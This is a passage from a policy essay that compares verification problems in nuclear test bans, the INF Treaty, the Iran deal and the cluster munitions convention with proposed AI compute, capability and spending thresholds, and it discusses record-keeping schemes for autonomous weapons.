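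Random error remained after the correction. Officials usually described the uncertainty as a factor of two, meaning that if they measured a test at 150 kilotons, there was a 95 percent chance that the true yield lay between 75 and 300. The Office thought combining several types of wave would reduce the factor to about 1.5, which would narrow the range to between 100 and 225.

In 1987 a Defense Department official told senators that a test estimated at 150 kilotons might, "with 95 percent probability", have a yield as high as 300. The Office considered this misleading. The chance of a 300-kiloton test registering at 150 or less was under 1 in 40, and for three such tests in a row it was about 1 in 64,000. A government that planned to cheat could not choose the direction of the random error, and its 300-kiloton test might just as easily be measured at 450. It could exploit a systematic error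 only if it knew the other side was underestimating its tests.

The Reagan administration nevertheless told Congress in March 1987 that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation". According to the Office, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had central estimates above the 150-kiloton limit, depending on the method. The same method put about as many American tests above the limit. One would expect this if both countries tested right up to the limit, since about half of such tests would measure slightly high. The seismologist Lynn Sykes and his colleagues estimated the six largest tests in Kazakhstan between 1976 and 1986 at 140 to 161 kilotons.

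The accusers also pointed out that the largest Soviet tests in Kazakhstan grew markedly about two years after the signing. The Soviet Union might have started cheating then, or it might have moved its bigger tests there from another site. Statistical studies, including one at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, found the overall pattern consistent with the limit. Ifft writes that, to his knowledge, it is still not known whether the Soviet Union ever exceeded it.

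In practice, the limit was somewhat higher than the number in the text. The Office compared a reading of 160 kilotons to driving at 58.7 miles per hour in a 55 zone, and thought a reading of about 180 to 190 would be needed to conclude that a violation was likely. Because bomb designers could not predict yields exactly, the two governments had also agreed that "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would not count as a violation.

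Better data could have settled much of the argument. The treaty required each side to give the other the geology of its test sites and the yields of past explosions there, but only after ratification. The US Senate did not approve ratification, partly because senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests well enough. From 1976 both countries observed the limit without exchanging the data they had agreed they needed to check it.

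The standard of proof also changed. In 1974 American officials accepted a factor-of-two uncertainty as adequate. The Reagan administration later wanted a factor of 1.3, the claimed accuracy of CORRTEX, an on-site technique it was promoting. The Office notes that many people suspected the administration had chosen the standard to fit the technique.

CORRTEX uses an electrical cable in a hole drilled near the bomb. The expanding shock wave crushes the cable, and the wave's speed indicates the yield. The method requires foreign technicians at the test site and a precise survey of the hole, since a one-metre error in its distance from the bomb changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

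Soviet scientists measured an American test in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and Americans measured a Soviet test in Kazakhstan on 14 September. In *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations for the Soviet Joint Verification*, Sykes and Ekstrom used seismic waves alone to calculate a yield of 113 kilotons for the Soviet test, very close to the on-site results. The agreement supported earlier findings that the Soviet Union had complied, and suggested that seismologists could measure yields well from a distance if they accounted correctly for the geology.

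New protocols followed in June 1990, and the treaty entered into force on 11 December, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Each side could now measure the other's tests above 50 kilotons on site. Soviet teams monitored two American tests before the United States stopped testing in 1992. American teams never used their new rights, because Mikhail Gorbachev had halted Soviet tests in 1991.

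### A clear line and a disputed missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, as Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* records. The later dispute concerned a Russian cruise missile, the 9M729, and neither side questioned the treaty's range limits.

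Under the INF Treaty, as printed by the Los Angeles Times (1987), once a country had tested or deployed a missile for weapon delivery, all missiles of that type counted as weapons. The treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly before its fuel ran out, so Russia couldn't show that a missile complied just by pointing to a short test flight.

The treaty allowed long flights from a fixed launcher on land if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. In 2018, Daniel Coats, then the US Director of National Intelligence, accused Russia of abusing this exception. According to his office's *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF)*, Russia first flew the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flew it less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. The Diplomat's *Revealed US Intelligence Chief Clarifies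 the Nature of Russia's INF Treaty Violation* (2018) explains that the short flights did not make the missile compliant, because Russia had already tested it to longer ranges.

Russia called the accusations "fabrications". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, Russia said the 9M729 was an upgraded short-range missile that had flown less than 480 kilometres when tested at maximum range in September 2017. Russian officers said it was longer than its predecessor because it carried a larger warhead and guidance system. Russia also accused the United States of having missile-defence launchers in Romania that could fire banned cruise missiles.

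A more exact definition of range would not have helped. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, which campaigns for missile defences, cites a US Air Force estimate of up to 2,500 kilometres, about five times the Russian figure. One of the two figures had to be badly wrong, whereas the argument over Soviet nuclear tests had often been about differences within the margin of error.

The American account is more specific, but the United States did not publish its data on the fixed-launcher flights. Coats said that Russia had refused to answer questions about those flights, and he thought it was asking for more information to learn how the United States had detected the violation. Protecting intelligence sources is a legitimate reason for secrecy, but it left outsiders to decide which government to believe.

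The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, and its Special Verification Commission met in 2016 and 2017 without resolving the matter. In January 2019 Russia offered to display the missile and demonstrate that it could not fly the prohibited distance, in return for a similar demonstration of the launchers in Romania. American officials replied that inspecting the missile would not confirm how far it could fly, and demanded that Russia destroy it. The United States withdrew on 2 August 2019 over compliance, but also because President Trump objected that the treaty did not bind China.

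### What counted towards 300 kilograms

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran, six major powers and the European Union limited Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium for fifteen years. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that reactors and bombs use. Iran could hold no more than 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride enriched to at most 3.67 percent, or the equivalent in other chemical forms. About a third of that compound's weight is fluorine, so the limit amounted to 202.8 kilograms of uranium.

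Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could weigh containers and analyse samples, but they also needed to know which material counted toward the limit. The deal exempted fuel assemblies made abroad for Iran's reactors, but Iran also had small amounts of enriched uranium in laboratory equipment and waste. A Joint Commission of the parties agreed to leave out some material that it judged unrecoverable.

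The commission at first kept these decisions confidential. In 2016 the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, argued that they were secret exemptions that had helped Iran appear compliant, while the US government denied that Iran had been allowed to exceed the limit. The parties published the decisions that December. Early in 2017 they agreed that uranium stuck in the pipes of a processing plant would not count either, and the official stockpile fell to about half the limit, although Iran had not shipped out or diluted that uranium. Material that nobody can practically recover is of little use for a bomb, but a critic could reasonably call this a convenient change to the count.

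By 2019 the parties had settled most of these questions. The United States had left the deal the year before, and Iran announced that it would stop observing the limit. On 1 July the IAEA verified that the stockpile, at about 205 kilograms of uranium, exceeded the limit by about 1 percent. Iran's foreign minister confirmed the breach the same day.

Iran maintained that the nuclear deal entitled it to reduce its commitments because the United States had reimposed sanctions. European governments disagreed, and measuring Iran's uranium could not settle the legal dispute. Verification worked as intended, but prompt detection did not restrain Iran once the bargain that had given it a reason to comply had collapsed. By 2021, Iran was enriching some uranium to 60 percent.

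### A definition with numbers in it

Cluster munitions open in the air and scatter smaller bombs, some of which fail to explode and later kill civilians. In 2006 the states parties to the CCW could not agree to negotiate a ban, so Norway invited willing governments to Oslo. In February 2007, 46 of them committed to concluding a treaty by the end of 2008 that would ban cluster munitions causing "unacceptable harm to civilians", though they had not yet agreed which munitions those were.

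The definition emerged from the negotiations, which ended in Dublin in May 2008. It covers munitions that release explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each. A weapon escapes the ban if it meets all five of these conditions:

- it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions;
- each weighs more than four kilograms;
- each is designed to detect and engage a single target object;
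- each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism;
- each has an electronic feature that deactivates it.

An inspector could check the first two conditions by opening a munition and weighing its contents. The third depends partly on design, and the chair of the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons rejected design as a criterion. That condition also describes a kind of autonomy, since these submunitions search for a target themselves.

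The numbers were a compromise that let some governments keep particular weapons, and no research had established that nine submunitions are acceptable and ten are not. Germany's SMArt 155 artillery shell and the Franco-Swedish BONUS each release two submunitions that search for armoured vehicles, and both fall within the exemption.

Some governments had preferred a limit on the failure rate, which is more closely tied to the harm the treaty is meant to prevent. But manufacturers' figures proved unreliable in war. The Israeli M85 submunition supposedly failed about 1 percent of the time, yet a study published by Norwegian People's Aid, which clears unexploded weapons, put the rate in southern Lebanon in 2006 at about 10 percent. The number and weight of submunitions are less direct measures of danger, but they are the same in testing and in battle.

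The order of events suggests that political agreement produced the definition. A later attempt within the CCW supports this. In 2011 its members considered a protocol that would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980. The criterion was simple to state, but they still did not adopt the protocol. Many governments thought it would legitimise newer weapons that the 2008 convention had already banned, while some large military powers would accept nothing stricter.

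But the definition also influenced the agreement. Without the exemption, Germany and France would have had to give up weapons they considered useful, and might have held out for weaker terms elsewhere. The governments that met in Oslo had an advantage over the Geneva group on autonomous weapons because they could go ahead without the states that opposed a ban. The United States, Russia and China remain outside the convention.

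### What made the limits workable

Counting rules mattered most in the Iranian case. Inspectors could identify a 1 percent excess because the parties had already decided how to count waste and uranium in pipes. If they had left those questions open, Iran could have disputed the total as well as its duty to respect the limit. The location rule for nuclear explosions similarly removed an argument over intent. The European guidelines on training compute settle some counting questions in advance, while California's shorter definition leaves more of them to a court.

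Access to the evidence made the biggest difference to the test ban. The limit stayed at 150 kilotons, but scientists on each side could now check their seismic estimates against measurements made next to the explosion. In the INF dispute, inspections had ended long before the accusations began. Even full access to the 9M729 might not have settled its range, but inspectors who regularly visited missile bases and factories would have had more evidence than photographs of a canister.

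The evidence that a treaty needs a body to settle disputes is weaker. The Iran nuclear deal's Joint Commission resolved practical questions about the stockpile while its members still wanted the deal to work. The INF commission could discuss the 9M729 missile but could not impose an answer on either government. The Cluster Munitions Convention has no permanent inspectorate, and its members rely mainly on reports and meetings. By the end of 2023, every member that had declared a stockpile had reported destroying it. States that choose to give up a weapon may need less policing than rivals who fear each other's arsenals.

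Training compute differs from these earlier cases in three ways. A training run sends no signal across borders comparable to the seismic waves from a large nuclear test, which other countries can detect without the tester's cooperation. Inspectors can reweigh uranium, but they cannot recount a training run's operations if the developer has deleted its records. Developers also keep getting more capability from the same number of operations, whereas a 150-kiloton explosion released as much energy in 1990 as in 1974.

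Measurement error also gives AI developers more room to evade a limit than it gave bomb designers. Bomb designers could not predict exactly how large an explosion would be or how foreign seismographs would read it, whereas a developer can monitor its operations during training and stop close to a chosen total. If the rules allow more than one estimation method, the developer can also pick the one that gives the lowest figure. That choice makes the error partly systematic, which is the kind the Office of Technology Assessment thought a cheater could exploit.

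The comparison is less discouraging for domestic rules, which mostly set triggers rather than limits and give regulators legal powers to demand evidence.

Calibration might partly carry over to compute thresholds. An inspector could run a job with a known number of operations on a developer's chips and measure their efficiency, much as scientists used explosions of known yield to calibrate a test site. This would narrow the range of plausible utilisation figures for similar work. But a developer can change its software, number format and chip settings after the inspection, whereas the rock under Kazakhstan stayed the same from one test to the next.

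## Rules that combine a number with a judgement

Some rules and proposals use a number for part of the test and leave the rest to somebody's judgement, while others replace compute with a different quantity. They do so because a more accurate count of operations would not make training compute a better proxy for danger, and no count can determine how much control a Harpy's crew should have.

### What a model can do

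A capability threshold attaches consequences to what a model can do. The best-known ones are in AI companies' own safety frameworks. In September 2026 OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1, its threshold for help with known chemical or biological weapons, but not CB-2, which concerns novel ones.

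These thresholds are defined in words, not numbers. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a model could count as Critical by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. A tester can count the systems a model breaks into, but somebody has to decide how many are enough and whether the test systems were as well defended as real ones. Anthropic's boundary depends on when a weapon becomes novel, and two biologists could read the same results and disagree about whether an altered version of a known pathogen qualifies.

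In both cases the company that built the model also wrote the threshold and decided whether the model had reached it. Its main evidence is the model's performance in tests, and tests can prove an ability more easily than they can rule one out. A model that fails to break into a well-defended system, for example, might have succeeded with more time or better tools. An outsider would therefore find it harder to confirm Anthropic's negative finding on CB-2 than a positive one.

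Outside testers can contribute results, but they do not decide the level. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to address the risks adequately. It also claims that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its own commitments in the past two years. California can hold a company to its published framework, but the company can revise the framework.

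Federal officials act as an outside check, but an unpredictable one. According to ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models on unspecified criteria. Without published criteria, a developer cannot know beforehand whether its model will pass, and nobody else can check whether officials treated two companies alike.

Legislators could write capability thresholds into law, but *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, predicts that this would discourage testing. A developer would have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brought legal duties. Such abilities are also likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess. OpenAI's announcement about Astra is some evidence against the worry about testing, since the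 company reported the highest level on its own scale. However, OpenAI had also written the rules on what would follow from that finding, and it would not have that choice under a statute.

A compute threshold can reduce the incentive to avoid testing if developers must test every model above it, because they could no longer escape the law by leaving a model untested. The European presumption partly does this by making the developer prove that its model poses no systemic risk. A company could still run weak tests, so the regulator would have to judge their quality as well as their results.

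### How much a company spends or earns

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that the law apply to companies instead of models. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. The figure is illustrative, and they suggest that a law could instead count only spending on compute.

AI developers have been compared with banks, whose safe products can become risky overnight because of a failure elsewhere in the firm. American regulators, by contrast, approve medicines product by product, which suits goods that rarely become more dangerous after they leave the factory. An AI company might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, or combine dozens of small models into one powerful system. Duties that depend on a single model's compute would not address either risk.

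They also expect training compute to become harder to define. If a model keeps learning after its release, a legislature would have to decide whether running it counts as training. A model above the threshold might also discover a more efficient design that its developer then uses to train a successor below the threshold, and the legislature would have to decide whether the successor inherits the first model's legal status. By contrast, *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls compute relatively straightforward to define, measure and verify. That description was more accurate when pre-training used nearly all of the training compute. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, industry observers estimated by mid-2025 that post-training used 10 to 20 percent.

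| Link | Capability threshold | $1 billion spending threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | Words about what a model can do | A sum of money, and words about which research counts |
| Application | Whether the test tasks match the words | Which projects and related companies to include |
| Measurement | Test results, which depend on the testers' effort | Accounting entries |
| Evidence | Records of the tests | Accounts, invoices and payrolls |
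| Decision | The developer, under today's company frameworks | A regulator, and then a court |

Company accounts are better evidence than training logs in one respect, because auditors, investors and tax authorities already examine them. But the sample text defines the relevant research by its aim of building models that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at or above the level of "typical human cognition". A company that spent $1.2 billion could claim that $300 million went on narrow products such as speech recognition. The regulator would then have to judge what each project was for.

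The state laws use revenue, which nobody has to sort by purpose. Suppose a start-up spends $2 billion on research, trains a model above California's compute threshold and has revenue of $50 million, below the state's $500 million test. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test would cover it fully, while California would impose only the lighter duties. If an established company with $600 million in revenue and $300 million in research spending trained such a model, California would impose the full duties, but Ball and Ramakrishnan's test would not cover the company.

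Tests based on money can also become outdated as methods improve. A company that spends $200 million may match what the leaders built a year or two earlier while staying below the $1 billion line without any deception. Ball and Ramakrishnan would probably accept this, since they want to spare smaller companies and concentrate on new risks at the frontier. They also argue that the set of leading companies changes more slowly than the models do, so legislators would have to revise the figure less often. That seems right for finding the leaders, but it doesn't help a regulator who worries about dangerous abilities wherever they appear.

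They also mention a mixed design, in which a model's characteristics determine whether the law covers its developer, but the duties apply to the whole company. California's law already resembles this. It covers a developer that has even one model above the compute threshold, and the developer's published framework then covers how it manages risk more generally.

### Training compute and target recognition

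None of these AI tests transfers easily to weapons, and training compute is the least suitable. According to CSET, compute correlates strongly with capability among models of a given type. A model that recognises vehicles in camera images is a very different type from a large language model and takes far less compute to train.

A rough estimate shows how much less. Suppose the model needs 10¹¹ operations to process one image. Training takes about three times as many, counting the backward pass. If the developer has a million images and runs through the whole set a hundred times, the total is:

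3 × 10¹¹ × 10⁶ × 100 = 3 × 10¹⁹ operations

This estimate is about 1/330,000 of the European threshold of 10²⁵. One H100 chip running at 40 percent of full speed would finish the training run in about 21 hours. Even if the estimate is a hundred times too low, the run would still be below the 10²² at which MIRI's draft treaty would begin monitoring.

A threshold low enough to cover this model would also cover software that inspects crops or reads medical scans. It would still miss weapons that rely on older methods, such as the Harpy and the Phalanx gun. A count of operations also would not distinguish a munition that waits for an operator's approval from the same munition with the approval requirement turned off, since both would run the same trained model.

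### Limits on time, area and targets

A treaty could instead limit how long a weapon searches, over what area, how many times it attacks and what it may attack. The December 2025 rolling text from the GGE on LAWS listed all four among the things states should limit to keep a weapon's effects under control. A separate clause called for "a defined perimeter" and restricted use to military objects. The text gave no figures for any of these limits.

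| Limit | December 2025 text | Position by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Types of target | States should limit them | Probably kept |
| Duration and area | States should limit them | Probably kept |
| Number of engagements | States should limit it | Less certain |
| Military objects only | Included | Gone from the July draft |
| Mission parameters | The system must not change them significantly without human intervention | Kept in some form |

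The evidence for the right-hand column comes mostly from the last weeks of the talks. In August the ICRC asked states to restore the restriction to military objects and to add a ban on weapons whose target profiles represent people.

According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair said on 3 September that one revised paragraph was essentially in line with the group's 2023 report, with clarifications to make it operational. Digital Watch notes that the 2023 report called for limits on target types, duration and the scope of operations, so these probably survived. It is less clear whether a limit on the number of engagements did. The next day, Türkiye's delegate referred to a sub-paragraph on mission parameters, according to a United Nations transcript. After the report's adoption, the chair told the Review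 Conference's preparatory committee that the report specifies how people exercise control and judgement, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

States could still add figures during the next two years of work, but one figure would suit very few situations. A thirty-minute limit might be too long for a munition searching near a town and too short for a ship's gun that has to stay in automatic mode through a day of expected attacks. The figures would also need counting rules. Each Harpy can attack only once, so a limit of one engagement per weapon would not restrict the use of a hundred of them. Drafters would have to count engagements by mission, which would require them to define a mission.

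Another option is to require the commander to choose and record a maximum duration, a perimeter, a number of strikes and the permitted targets before each launch. People could still dispute whether those limits were reasonable, but an investigator could check as a matter of fact whether the weapon stayed within them. If the commander authorised 40 minutes over 12 square kilometres and the munition struck after 55 minutes, the investigator could establish the breach without first deciding what "context-appropriate" control means.

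The rolling text contained part of this design, since it called for mission parameters that the system could not significantly change by itself. But a commander could choose limits so generous that no weapon would ever reach them, so somebody would still have to judge the commander's choice.

### Records of who decided

An investigator could check those limits only with records from the armed force that used the weapon. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, propose a way to stop the force from rewriting such records later. They wrote for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and other experts, and had in mind a treaty that banned autonomous attacks but allowed remotely operated weapons. They consider it virtually impossible to verify that a weapon's software contains no autonomous mode, so they would check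 afterwards who controlled each attack:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander.
2. A sealed device at the station calculates a hash of this record and adds the time of the command to attack. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box" because its hardware and software are open to inspection.
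3. The station sends the hash and time to a second glass box on the weapon, which separately records when the weapon fires. The command must come before the shot.
4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation periodically collect the hashes, while the state keeps the records themselves.
5. If a particular attack looks suspicious, the organisation asks for the record and checks that it still produces the same hash.

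Shavit's scheme for training runs also uses hashes to fix evidence in place before anyone asks to see it. In the weapons scheme, the times could also help investigators decide whether an operator had merely rubber-stamped the machine's proposals. If one operator approved forty strikes in eighty seconds, the record would show an average of two seconds per decision. The parties would still have to judge whether two seconds is enough, but they would no longer dispute how long the operator had.

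Gubrud and Altmann would require the commander to make that judgement with enough information to tell combatants from civilians without relying on the machine's own assessment, and to hold fire otherwise. They criticise the Pentagon's directive for leaving unclear whether an operator must mark a target on the screen or can simply say "Go".

Armed forces may object to sharing any information about their operations with outsiders. The scheme limits what they would reveal, since nobody can reconstruct a record from its hash. In *Verification Is Possible* (2024), the physicist Jürgen Altmann suggests that states release the records only when they no longer matter to the fighting, probably after some months but not much more than a year. The scheme doesn't require source code, but even long after a battle, a video from the operator's console could reveal how good a country's sensors are or where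 its troops were.

A delayed check also comes too late to stop an unlawful attack. Gubrud and Altmann acknowledge a significant risk that states would secretly prepare autonomous modes for weapons they had declared under human control. A government could keep such a mode for a major war, when it might care little about an inquiry the following year. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann answer that the prospect of later exposure should deter states, and that inspections and intelligence should reveal any programme large enough to pose a strategic threat. This answer is more plausible for a new class of weapon, which needs extensive testing, than for a software change to one already in service.

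The hardest problem is ensuring that a record exists for every attack. A matching hash proves only that nobody has altered a given record. The device on the weapon helps, because a shot with no earlier command from a control station would stand out, but only if the state has registered the weapon and the device survives. For munitions that destroy themselves on impact, Altmann proposes sending the data to the control station before the strike. An enemy could prevent this by jamming the radio link, and armed forces want autonomous weapons partly because they can keep working when the link fails.

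Investigators could look for missing records by comparing the hashes with evidence from the battlefield. Altmann suggests looking for reactions that seem too fast for a person, or a swarm that splits into more groups than the available operators could control. He says the scheme still needs development and testing, and that researchers should systematically study ways of cheating it. He thinks the added cost would be negligible because armed forces already routinely record remotely controlled attacks.

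The scheme also only partly fits the Geneva text. Paragraph 25 depends on what a system is capable of, and a record of one attack under human control doesn't show that the weapon could not have attacked alone. The record could show whether people had determined the specific target, which decides whether the exclusion applies. A Harpy receives no human command at the moment of attack, so the hash would have to cover the orders and settings at launch. An investigator could then check whether the crew had chosen one air-defence battery or every radar in the valley.

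### Lists of weapons

States could avoid some disputes over capability by naming the systems they mean. Gubrud and Altmann suggest that a treaty could exclude simple devices such as proximity fuses, mines and heat-seeking missiles, either by listing them all or by giving typical examples. They would also permit some human-supervised defences against incoming projectiles. Sub-paragraph C of the December text left room for such a list.

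An annex that named the Harpy as covered would end the argument about whether matching radar signals counts as identifying a target. Inspectors have used similar lists before. Under the now-defunct Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, states supplied photographs of their existing types of weapon, along with the gun calibre and unladen weight of tanks and some other armoured vehicles. Altmann would like states to exchange similar data on remotely controlled weapons, including their size.

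A software update can change a weapon's autonomy, but not a tank's calibre or weight. An update could give a munition on the excluded list a mode for choosing its own targets without changing its name, shape or weight. A manufacturer could also sell a slightly different weapon under a new name, much as Nvidia replaced the A100 with the A800. A list of typical examples would cover new products better, but somebody would have to judge how closely each product resembled the examples. Updating an exhaustive list under the CCW would require consensus, so a state could block the addition of its own weapon.

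A catalogue of situations might suit paragraph 25 better than a catalogue of weapons, because the paragraph's exclusion depends on what people do before an attack. According to UNODA, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research ran four workshops during the last session of the talks, using realistic scenarios with questions about humanitarian law. Experts could list a Harpy launched at a known battery and a Harpy sent to search a valley as separate cases, and revise them when the software changed. The catalogue would guide commanders and lawyers, but it would bind only states that agreed to be bound.
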